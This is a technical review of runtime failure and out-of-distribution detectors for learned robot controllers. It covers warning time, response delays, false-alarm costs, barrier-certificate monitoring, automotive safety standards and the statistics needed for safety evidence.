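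A detector can do more than raise an alarm. In the CheckVLA system, the strength of the alarm determines how far the new plan may depart from the old one. When Liu and colleagues shuffled these strengths between episodes but left the timing of the alarms unchanged, the share of rescued runs fell from 16.9% to 14.4%. So information from a detector can make a fallback more effective and might extend the time in which it works. Because the fallback then depends on the detector's output, researchers have to test the two together to find the required buffer.

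### Delays between the alarm and the response

In the robot-arm simulation, the fallback could take over on any chosen step at no cost in time. A real system loses time before and after the alarm. The sensors deliver their readings late and the detector needs time to calculate. After the alarm, the system has to hand over control, and the arm has to brake. The time left over is

$$m = t_b - b_{\text{req}} - d_{\text{sense}} - d_{\text{compute}} - d_{\text{switch}} - d_{\text{brake}}$$

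and the alarm is in time only if $m$ is zero or more. Here $t_b$ counts from the moment the sensors take the reading that triggers the alarm. If the log instead records when the alarm reached the fallback, as a good log should, $t_b$ already includes the sensing and computing delays, and subtracting them again would count them twice. The same applies to braking if the replays used a realistic stop. The physical trials in *PREFAIL* did, because the robot had to come to rest in each one.

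In the weakening-motor example, seven steps were available to stop the arm. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second, the sensor reading arrives one step late, the detector needs two steps, the handover takes one and the arm needs three to stop. These delays use all seven steps, so the arm stops at step 25, the last step at which stopping keeps the box from falling. If the arm moved faster or carried more weight and needed four steps to stop, the box would fall.

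Liu and colleagues measured how much such delays cost. They started from the same alarms in the CheckVLA tests and varied the time until the new plan took effect:

| Delay | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite after the alarm | 55.8% | 53.2% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% |
| Ignore the alarm and wait for the next regular plan | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |

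Each figure is the share of disturbed runs in which the robot completed its task. With a delay of ten steps (one second), responding to the alarm was slightly worse than ignoring it, although the detector and its alarms were the same in every column.

The study's main results assume a delay of exactly three steps, or 300 milliseconds. The median measured time for a rewrite was 286 milliseconds, so a typical rewrite would finish in time, but some would take longer. On a real robot, these slower rewrites would make some timely alarms too late. Designers should therefore subtract a delay that the system rarely exceeds from the warning time, instead of the median delay.

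## What do early alarms cost in false alarms?

A detector that raises an alarm on the first step of every episode has the longest possible buffer time. If the box would fall at step 40, the buffer is 39 steps, and every drop that stopping the arm could prevent counts as caught in time. But the arm would never lift a box, even in the 99 of 100 undisturbed episodes that it would otherwise have finished. Buffer time therefore means little unless the study also reports how often the same detector, at the same threshold, stops the arm unnecessarily.

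### From one step to a whole episode

Haider and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from undisturbed steps. In 100 undisturbed episodes of 50 steps each, for example, 50 of the 5,000 steps would set off false alarms.

What matters to someone running the arm is the share of episodes with at least one alarm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, the share for 50 steps would be

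$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

A threshold that sounds strict would then stop about two undisturbed episodes in five.

Real scores aren't independent. An arm in a slightly unusual pose is usually still in it one step later, so flagged steps bunch together. The 50 flagged steps could all be in one episode or spread across 50, so flagging 1% of steps could affect anywhere from 1% to 50% of episodes. If the flagged steps came in runs of five, with one run per episode, they would affect 10% of episodes. Haider and colleagues don't report what share of their undisturbed episodes contain a flagged step.

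Designers can avoid the problem by calibrating on episodes instead of steps. They take the highest score from each undisturbed episode and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. This needs several hundred episodes, because with only 100 the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring episodes. It also reduces warning time. If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode allows a false alarm on only one step in 5,000. This requires a higher threshold, which can delay alarms but never make them earlier.

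Even a false-alarm rate set per episode can exceed its target on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds meant to raise alarms in 5% of successful episodes. On held-out episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that checks for a stalled arm had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, and a monitor that reads the controller's internal activations averaged 26.5%.

### Warnings that come by luck

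False alarms also inflate a detector's in-time detection rate. Suppose the box drops at step 30 and the fallback needs 12 steps. Any alarm from step 1 to step 18 then counts as in time. A program that ignores the observations and fires at random on 1% of steps would have an in-time detection rate of $1 - 0.99^{18}$, or 16.5%.

This puts some of the robot-arm results in doubt. Stopping the arm prevented heavy-box drops only with about 19 steps of warning on average. If a typical drop came at step 33, which is a guess, random alarms at the same rate would be in time for 13% of the drops. The nearest-neighbour detector caught 10% in time and the LSTM detector 13%, so chance could explain both results. The dynamics model's 43% is hard to explain by chance. Bunched alarms would be in time by chance less often, but a low in-time rate still needs to be compared with a random baseline.

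A better baseline uses the detector's own false alarms. For each drop, researchers can find the last step at which the fallback still worked and calculate the share of undisturbed episodes with an alarm by that step. This preserves the bunching of false alarms and any tendency the detector has to fire early in an episode. A baseline is just as useful when a monitor seems late, because even random alarms came after the recoverability horizon in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

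### Alarms in disturbed episodes without a drop

Haider and colleagues reported false-positive rates alongside their in-time detection rates. Averaged over the five disturbances, the false-positive rates were 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour detector, 0.84 for the LSTM detector and 0.81 for the dynamics model. They explain only that they calculated false positives "in the opposite way" to true positives, so the rates' denominator is unclear.

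The rounded published rates are consistent with taking the disturbed episodes that had no critical drop and calculating the share in which the detector raised an alarm. The table gives the counts we would expect if the rates were calculated this way, with the published rates in brackets.

| Disturbance | Episodes without a critical drop | Nearest-neighbour | LSTM | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
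| Big box | 48 | 48 (1.00) | 47 (0.98) | 47 (0.98) |
| Heavy box | 70 | 28 (0.40) | 38 (0.54) | 39 (0.56) |
| Sphere | 64 | 62 (0.97) | 62 (0.97) | 63 (0.98) |
| Box position | 88 | 76 (0.86) | 62 (0.70) | 46 (0.52) |
| Moving box | 32 | 32 (1.00) | 32 (1.00) | 32 (1.00) |
| Total | 302 | 246 | 241 | 227 |

This is a reconstruction, but the obvious alternatives fit worse. The rates can't come from undisturbed episodes, because each detector would then have the same rate in every row. They also don't seem to include the drops that stopping the arm could not prevent. Including those would give 68 episodes for the sphere, and no count out of 68 gives a rate that rounds to 0.98.

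On this reading, most of the alarms correctly flagged a novel situation that turned out not to be dangerous. With the big box, the dynamics model fired in time for 51 of the 52 drops, but also in 47 of the 48 episodes without a drop. An operator can tell from the alarm that the box is unusual, but can tell almost nothing about whether it will fall. A higher threshold would help only if the dangerous big-box episodes scored as more novel than the harmless ones, and nothing in the detectors' design ensures that.

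When the box was near the table's edges, the nearest-neighbour detector gave the earliest alarms and caught 11 of the 12 drops in time, but it also fired in 76 of the 88 episodes without a drop. The arm failed its task in only 11 of the 100 episodes with this disturbance, so at least 65 of those 76 alarms would have stopped an arm that was going to succeed. False alarms with the big box did less harm, because the arm failed anyway in at least 34 of the 48 episodes without a drop.

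With the heavy box, the nearest-neighbour detector fired in 40% of the episodes without a drop. Random alarms over 50 independent steps would produce about the same rate, 39.5%. This and the detector's in-time rate of 10% suggest that it hardly responded to the extra weight.

The two published rates aren't quite comparable, because an alarm on any of the 50 or so steps of a harmless episode counts as false, but an alarm in a dangerous episode must come before the deadline to count as a success. Still, the dynamics model raised 227 alarms in harmless disturbed episodes and caught 122 drops in time. These figures exclude any alarms in ordinary operation. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific".

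### Predicting the violation instead of the novelty

One option is to train a monitor to predict safety violations directly. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does this with recorded episodes labelled "safe" or "unsafe". At every step, its monitor estimates the probability that the current episode will end in a violation.

The monitor uses the controller's Q-values (the estimated returns of the possible actions), not the observations. To reduce the number of different states, it divides every Q-value by a fixed width, rounds up, and treats states with the same results as one group. With a width of 0.2, Q-values of 0.45 and 0.55 both become 3. In a highway-driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. The monitor records which groups the episode has visited so far, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction) turns that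 record into a probability.

The trees' outputs differ somewhat, so the method also puts an interval around their average. The alarm can be set to go off when the upper end of the interval, the average, or the lower end reaches 50%. Within an episode, the upper end never reaches 50% later than the other two.

The team tested the rules on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks. A cart that balances a pole must stay within 2.4 units of the centre, an underpowered car in a valley must not roll over the left-hand edge, and a car on a three-lane highway must not hit another vehicle. Each cell in the table gives the mean warning time before a violation, the shortest in brackets, and the number of false alarms.

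| What has to reach 50% | Cart with pole | Car in the valley | Car on the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 104.5 steps (67), 11 false | 74.2 steps (57), 2 false | 3.1 steps (1), 46 false |
| Average | 96.5 steps (46), 2 false | 62.7 steps (32), 1 false | 2.9 steps (1), 40 false |
| Lower end of the interval | 83.4 steps (8), 0 false | 50.8 steps (19), 1 false | 3.0 steps (1), 38 false |

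For the cart, the strictest rule removed all 11 false alarms but cut the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8. A fallback that needs ten steps would work in every case with the rule that gave 11 false alarms, but would fail at least once with the strictest rule.

With the upper-end rule, the monitor predicted all 99 violations with the cart, all 132 in the valley, and 40 of 59 on the highway. Its false-positive rate on the highway was about 5%, but safe episodes were so much more common than collisions that 46 of the 86 alarms were false. The mean warning was about three steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues didn't test a fallback, so it isn't clear whether three steps would be enough to avoid a collision.

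The average alarm times in the highway results are misleading. The lower-end rule is the strictest, so it can't raise an alarm before the other rules in any episode. Yet its alarms came at step 3.6 on average, and the upper-end rule's came at step 4.0. The lower-end rule probably missed some of the collisions that the upper-end rule caught late, and the average leaves out missed collisions.

The paper interprets the interval as a 95% range for the true probability of a violation, but that interpretation is too strong. The interval's width is the spread among the trees divided by the square root of their number, so adding trees would shrink it towards zero even if all of them had learned from the same unrepresentative episodes. The three rules are better understood as three settings of one sensitivity control.

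The larger limitation is the need for recorded violations. The training sets contained 215 unsafe episodes for the cart, 279 for the valley and 222 for the highway. Even if the undisturbed robot arm had a critical drop in 3% of episodes, about the highest rate that its test results allow, collecting 200 drops would take more than 6,000 episodes. Recording drops with heavy boxes and spheres would be quicker, but then the monitor would learn about heavy boxes and spheres, not about the next disturbance that nobody foresaw. The team's controllers also ran in the environments they had trained in. When an episode reached a group of states that was missing from the training data, the monitor ignored it, which is exactly the moment at which an OOD detector should fire. (The published version also requires a fixed list of actions, so it would need changes for an arm whose actions are four continuous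 numbers.)

### A limit on false alarms over the whole episode

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this rise in false-alarm probability from 1% to 39.5% over repeated checks in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their method limits the probability of a false alarm over an entire episode, however many steps the monitor checks.

It starts from a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a non-negative number to every state. $B$ must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and in safe states its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the value of $B$ at the start. A starting value of 0.05, for example, means a risk of at most 5%.

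When the surroundings change, $B$ may start to rise on average, and the certificate no longer holds. The monitor tests for this by placing imaginary bets that $B$ will rise. It begins with a capital of 1 and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t)]\bigr)$$

The monitor must choose the stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ before the next state is known, and must keep it small enough that the capital can't become negative. If $B$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the stake is 5, the capital grows by 10%. As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average. Then, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm over the whole episode is at most 5%.

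Limiting false alarms this way delays the alarm. Capital that starts at 1 needs 32 gains of 10% in a row to reach 20. The limit also applies to only one episode at a time. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5% over 1,000 episodes, designers could allow each episode one thousandth of that risk. The alarm would then require a capital of 20,000, which takes 104 such gains.

The threshold can also change during the episode. A lower threshold at the start allows earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. In one of the team's settings, the threshold starts at about 7.4 instead of 20, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues show that if any threshold fixed in advance falls below $1/\alpha$ at any step, some sequence of capital values will break the 5% limit.

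The monitor was tested on the robot controller $\pi_{0.5}$ in three simulated household tasks, with faults such as a constant push on the hand or movement commands rotated by 180 degrees. The event was the arm leaving a box-shaped workspace, and the fallback locked the arm. Without a fallback, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs.

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per episode | Faulty runs that still left the workspace |
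|---|---|---|
| Low at first, then rising | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| High at first, then falling | 10% | 65 |

The 27% follows from the paper's formula. No fault-free run raised an alarm even with the low initial threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate may be far below the limit. In some combinations of task and fault, the arm left the workspace after 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm.

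The guarantee depends on a valid certificate for ordinary conditions, which is difficult to find when the controller is a neural network. The monitor must also be able to calculate $B$ from what it observes, and the controller and certificate must stay fixed during an episode. If the certificate was wrong from the start, the 5% limit doesn't apply, and the monitor may raise alarms in ordinary runs.

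Here too, an alarm counts as false only if the certificate still holds, whether or not the system is in danger. In one test, Cao and colleagues invalidated a simulated oscillator's certificate by adding a disturbance. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but none of the runs became unsafe. As with the big box, the alarms correctly detected the change but were useless for predicting harm. Cao and colleagues say clearly that their monitor tests the certificate and doesn't predict unsafe states.

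### When stopping the robot saves time

How many false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm saves and what it costs, so these rates alone can't determine it. In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for a simple fallback of stopping the robot, resetting the scene and trying again. They measure all costs in resets and set the cost of time so that a median successful episode costs a tenth of a reset.

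A correct alarm saves the rest of an episode that would have failed anyway. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. The two balance when the share of successful episodes with a false alarm is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C}$$

The published figures for the stalled-arm monitor with OpenVLA-OFT show how the formula works:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
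| $p$ | share of episodes that fail | 0.1372 |
| $d$ | share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| $c$ | cost of one step | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| $T_f$ | length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
| $t_d$ | mean alarm time in failed episodes | step 133 |
| $\Delta$ | one reset, minus the time saved by cutting a successful episode short | 0.944 |
| $C$ | expected cost of completing the task without a monitor | 0.297 |

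An alarm in a failed episode saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so it saves 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm wastes 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets, about as much as 14 correct alarms save. With 0.159 failures for every success, the monitor would break even if it raised false alarms in 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241 = 1.01% of successful episodes, but it raised them in 7.25%.

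Of 1,000 attempts, 137 would fail and 863 would succeed. The alarms would save about 11 resets' worth of time in the failures and waste about 78 resets' worth in the successes. With the controller $\pi_{0.5}$, the monitor would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 0.45%, but the rate was 7.04%. With OpenVLA-OFT, even a detector that recognised every failure on the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 3%, because a failure takes so little time compared with a reset.

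The team evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set with five of the usual scores: three versions of AUROC, AUCPDT and a timing score. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 were in the monitors' favour. Measured by the cost of intervening, however, none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening. The gap is large, although the counts overlap too much to serve as independent tests.

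The accuracy scores were inflated because every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so counting an episode's steps was enough to get a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Comparing scores only within an early part of each episode lowered the stalled-arm monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

Simple baselines were also hard to beat. A timer that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT episode still running at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, required 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, while the stalled-arm monitor required 0.084 more. Beating random alarms was a weak test, because a version of the monitor with its score reversed also beat them on all four test sets.

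Choosing thresholds to minimise cost didn't make the monitors worth using. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and fallback then never raised an alarm on the held-out episodes. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery, which has a lower cost, helped more. It cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving with either full-strength controller. Monitors are also more useful when the controller fails often. With a deliberately weakened controller that failed in 34% of episodes, the monitor that reads internal activations reduced the cost slightly.

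### Putting a price on the harm

RESCUE's conclusion doesn't apply to safety-critical events. Every failure was a timeout, and the losses counted didn't include injury or damage, so an alarm could only save time.

The formula can take in harm. Suppose every failure causes harm worth $H$ resets unless an alarm prevents it, and the alarms prevent it in a share $w$ of failures. The saving per failure then grows by $wH$. The cost of a false alarm grows as well, because it replaces a run that would have been safe with a new attempt that might not be:

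$$f^*_H = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d) + wH}{\Delta + C + \frac{p}{1-p}H}$$

With the published OpenVLA-OFT figures and invented values for $w$ and $H$, the affordable false-alarm rates are:

| Cost of the harm | Alarms prevent half of it | Alarms prevent a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 resets | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 resets | 28.5% | 6.1% |
| 100 resets | 46.5% | 9.3% |

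If the alarms prevent half of the harm, the monitor's 7.25% becomes worthwhile once the harm is slightly worse than one reset, and a broken cup could be enough. If they prevent only a tenth, the harm has to be about 18 times as bad as a reset. Whether the monitor is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on detection in time, which buffer time measures.

In these examples, the highest false-alarm rate that a monitor can justify never exceeds $w$, however large $H$ becomes. A monitor that prevented 5% of the harm could not justify false alarms in 7.25% of successful episodes, even if the harm were a death, because the extra attempts would cause more harm than the alarms prevented.

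In the robot arm's disturbed episodes, the dynamics model caught 62% of the drops in time, but by the reconstruction above it also raised an alarm in 75% of the episodes without a drop. Without the detector and its fallback, there were 198 drops and 302 episodes without a drop. With them, 76 drops would remain, and only 75 episodes would finish with neither a drop nor an alarm. If someone simply restarted the arm after each alarm, under the same mix of disturbances, there would be about 101 drops for every 100 uninterrupted episodes without a drop, compared with 66 without a detector. The alarms reduce harm only if the arm stays stopped or someone deals with the cause before restarting it, for example by removing the heavy box.

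## What must a warning-time study show to count as safety evidence?

Suppose a warehouse wants to use the robot arm with the dynamics-model detector and a fallback that stops the arm. The operator first has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The finding that the detector caught 62% of the drops in time could be part of that evidence, but on its own it proves little about the warehouse because it comes from one simulated table and five disturbances that the researchers chose.

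Haider and colleagues add a second argument to the safety case, about how much confidence the first one deserves. It has three parts:

| Part | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted context | Do the designers understand which unfamiliar situations could arise? | The limits of the intended use and the kinds of novelty possible within them |
| Asserted solution | Is there valid evidence that the detector finds such situations? | The detector and the test method |
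| Asserted inference | Do the detector and fallback together reduce harm? | The threshold and the fallback |

Buffer times are evidence about the detector, so they mainly support the asserted solution. Replays that test the fallback also support the asserted inference. Neither can show that the testers chose the right disturbances. Haider and colleagues present their experiments as an illustration of possible pitfalls, not as a finished safety case.

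### Disturbances that somebody chose

The robot-arm results depend heavily on the disturbance. If every alarm in time prevented its drop and no alarm caused one, the dynamics model and the stop would leave anything from 1 drop per 100 episodes with the big box to 48 with the moving box. The rate that a warehouse should expect is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i q_i\, c_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of episodes with disturbance $i$, $c_i$ is the share of those episodes that would have an event without the fallback, and $r_i$ is the in-time detection rate over all events. The study provides $c_i$ and $r_i$, but $q_i$ depends on the warehouse. Equal weights, which probably don't match any actual warehouse, give about 15 drops per 100 disturbed episodes.

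The sum leaves out any disturbance that nobody thought of, and running more episodes with the same five disturbances wouldn't add it. Because nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might go wrong, a confidence interval on the robot-arm results accounts for chance variation in the starting positions but not for the choice of disturbances.

Haider and colleagues recommend choosing disturbances systematically, by working out how novelty could appear in a task instead of trying to list particular events. It might appear in a single state, in a sequence of states, or in how the surroundings respond to an action. Their five disturbances changed the box's size, weight, shape, position and motion. None affected a sensor or the arm's motors, so the results provide no evidence about disturbances to either. A more demanding test would have a second team choose the disturbances after the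 first team had fixed the detector and its threshold, so that the first team couldn't tune the detector to them, even unintentionally.

A statistical guarantee doesn't remove this problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) ranks a detector's errors on ordinary transitions and uses the error at a chosen rank as the alarm threshold. The stated confidence level assumes that these calibration data are plentiful and representative of training. Because the data contain only ordinary transitions, they can be used to limit false alarms but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee how often an unfamiliar disturbance will set off the alarm.

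### The deadline in car safety

Car engineers already work with a deadline for detecting and responding to faults. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, includes the term "fault-tolerant time interval" in its vocabulary (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). The term means the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together take less time than this interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

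In the example of the weakening motor, the box hits the floor 30 steps after the fault, and the alarm comes 8 steps after it. That seems to leave 22 steps for the reaction. But stopping the arm helps only until 15 steps before the impact. A system that took 20 steps to stop would meet the 30-step limit and still drop the box. The interval therefore has to end at the last useful intervention, not at the impact:

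$$d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{react}} \leq (t_c - t_0) - b_{\text{req}}$$

For the motor, the right-hand side is 15 steps, of which detection uses 8 and leaves 7.

Car engineers also have trouble with this end point. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The interval is then the shortest measured time from the fault to a chosen score. Measuring the required buffer with replays replaces the same kind of judgement.

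The fault-tolerant time interval is a minimum, but Haider and colleagues publish only mean required buffers. A safety case also needs the longest required buffers, since the mean is too short for any drop that needs more warning. Even the shortest interval found in testing is provisional, because further tests may find a shorter one.

The term "reaction time" is used for two different quantities. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), which covers systems that dose insulin automatically, uses it for the time from an alert to the hazard. This is the same quantity as buffer time, so longer is better. In car safety, it means the time the system takes to reach a safe state after detection, which should be short.

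The comparison with ISO 26262 is limited because a heavy box, unlike a failing motor, isn't a fault. Every part of the arm works as built, but the controller can't handle the load. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a runtime monitor can nevertheless serve as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism by detecting failures of an AI component and triggering a safe state. An OOD detector could have the same role, but someone would still have to demonstrate that the whole sequence, from detection to safe state, finishes in time.

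### Monitoring after release

A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a system's specification or performance is inadequate. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets defined acceptance criteria, and must set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. Haider and colleagues find the standard vague about what these criteria should be for machine learning.

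ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both older standards to AI components. Its clause on operation covers technical safety measures, the collection of field data and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. Developers also need a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

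An OOD detector could be one of the technical measures, since it acts within an episode. Field monitoring collects evidence over a much longer period. It can supply the shares $q_i$ and uncover disturbances that nobody tested, but it can't supply buffer times for the alarms that worked, because a prevented drop looks the same as a false alarm. Field records contain the drops the system failed to prevent, and designers can add the conditions of those drops to their tests.

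The rule on new approval matters because Haider and colleagues recommend updating the controller and detector continuously. A retrained controller may grip or move differently, so the old thresholds, buffer times and deadlines may no longer apply. Designers would have to repeat at least part of the warning-time study after each update.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project makes its own argument that its system is safe, because ISO considers AI applications too varied for detailed requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into targets for the AI component. A designer still has to work out how high the in-time detection rate must be. ISO/PAS 8800's section on deriving detailed requirements also concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns from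 labelled examples, so it would need some adaptation for a reinforcement-learning controller. All of these standards apply to road vehicles, so for a warehouse robot they are only models to borrow from.

The 2018, 2022 and 2024 editions are current, but all are due for revision. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. It has also sent its members a draft third edition of Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, for comment.

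### How many events are enough?

With the box near the table's edges, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 11 of 12 drops in time, or 92%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval would give 76% to 107%, and a rate above 100% is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

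Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of events and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 11 of 12 events, the interval runs from 64.6% to 98.5%, so the true miss rate could be as high as about one drop in three.

The dynamics model caught 9 of the same 12 drops (interval 47% to 91%). Even if the nearest-neighbour detector caught those nine and two more, chance alone would give both extra catches to the same detector half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. The results for the heavy box are more convincing. The dynamics model caught 13 of 30 drops (27% to 61%) and the nearest-neighbour detector caught 3 of 30 (3% to 26%).

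A safety case may have to claim that misses are rare. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of $n$ events in a row without a miss would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. A study therefore needs 299 events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, or 473 events if there is one miss. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 events without a miss.

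Collecting 299 critical drops would take about 2,500 episodes, because only 12 episodes in 100 had one when the box was near the table's edges. A simulator can run that many, but a physical robot would take a long time. The 254 real movements in *PREFAIL* would be too few even if every one had ended in a fall and the monitor had detected every fall.

### Episodes that resemble one another

These calculations assume that events are independent. If 30 drops start from almost the same box position, a detector that catches one will probably catch the others, so they are worth much less than 30 separate tests. A rough correction is

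$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of events in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With ten groups of 30 events and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 events count as only about 44. If the detector missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 7% instead of 1%.

In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how much treating related episodes as independent narrows a 95% interval. Their main test used 481 variants of ten basic tasks. When they treated episodes as independent, the interval for the stalled-arm monitor's excess cost over never intervening ran from 0.029 to 0.139 resets per completed task. When they resampled whole basic tasks instead, it ran from 0.023 to 0.279, more than twice as wide. The wider interval is still above zero, so the monitor did worse on this measure than never intervening. They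 warn that even this interval may be too narrow, because ten tasks are few.

Replaying an episode more times gives a better estimate of whether its failure was recoverable, but it doesn't add independent failures. RESCUE's 128,340 replayed branches come from 1,562 original episodes, of which 262 failed.

The robot-arm episodes also all appear to come from a single trained controller. A second training run with the same settings might produce a different grip, with different weaknesses. Mittag and colleagues trained ten controllers for each environment, which gives a better basis for claims about a training method. A claim about one controller that will go into operation has to rest on tests of that controller.

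### Checks on the test itself

Designers have to set the threshold on episodes that the detector has not learned from. Each state stored in the nearest-neighbour detector is zero distance from itself, so a threshold based on those distances would be zero, and practically every new state would set off the alarm. Haider and colleagues avoided this by recording a separate set of undisturbed episodes. In RESCUE, the simpler monitors used separate episodes for setting and testing the threshold, but both sets included the same basic tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore don't claim that the false-alarm rates would hold for new tasks.

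A study that replays episodes needs to check that the replays match the originals when there is no intervention. If they don't, a prevented drop may be due to the replay and not the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states, and all of them reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But a stricter test, without any added randomness, showed that replays of tasks with sensor noise did not reproduce the observations correctly, so matching joint movements had not guaranteed a faithful replay. The team fixed the error and reran the affected episodes.

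With the added randomness switched off, an episode that originally failed should fail again if the controller continues. All 61 failures with a valid replay of this kind did, and 31 of them were still recoverable with the scripted recovery. Haider and colleagues also rely on exact replays but report no such check. They could have rerun each episode without the fallback and confirmed that the box fell at the same step.

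A study should also check whether episode length alone predicts failure. In RESCUE, where every failure ran to the time limit, a step count reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and on three held-out sets of tasks. Researchers can detect such a cue by testing a timer alongside the monitor. They can also compare scores at the same step of each episode, or let all episodes run for the same length. The timer is also a useful baseline for buffer time, because if drops tend to happen late, an alarm at a fixed step will often come in time without using any observations.

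RESCUE also includes a decoy monitor with access to the correct answers. It passed every criterion on all four test sets, including achieving a lower cost than never intervening. None of the real monitors passed that cost test, but the decoy's success shows that it was possible to pass.

### Switching the detector and fallback on and off

An in-time detection rate is still a prediction of what the detector and fallback would do together. Haider and colleagues never let an alarm trigger the fallback. Their replays covered only the episodes with a critical drop, so they didn't test the effect of stopping the arm after the many alarms in other episodes, where some stops might have caused a drop.

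A closed-loop test measures the combined effect directly. The testers run an episode with the fallback off, then repeat it from the same starting conditions with the detector controlling the fallback. Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes:

| | No event with the fallback on | Event with the fallback on |
|---|---|---|
| Event with the fallback off | Prevented | Not prevented |
| No event with the fallback off | No change | Caused |

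The fallback's benefit is the number of events it prevents minus the number it causes. If it prevented 130 drops and caused 10, there would be 120 fewer drops, regardless of the in-time detection rate. This difference already includes the effects of computing delays, braking and alarms that came early but at a bad moment. On a physical robot, where no two runs are identical, testers can estimate this benefit by switching the fallback on or off at random.

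The test should also count finished tasks, because a robot arm can avoid dropping objects by never moving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which evaluates monitors for a car's perception system, states the aim as increasing safety without reducing availability.

The 2026 tests by Cao and colleagues come close to this design. With a learned controller and the most sensitive threshold, the monitor and fallback reduced how often the arm left its workspace, from 46% to 11% of faulty runs. The event counted was a boundary crossing, so these figures don't measure injury or damage.

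In the 2026 CheckVLA tests, the robot completed more disturbed runs when it responded promptly to alarms than when it ignored them. This is direct evidence that the alarms and rewrites helped the robot finish its tasks, but not that they prevented harm. In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used recorded episodes to calculate the effect of stopping, and used replayed branches to calculate the effect of the scripted recovery. They did not run monitors and fallbacks live.

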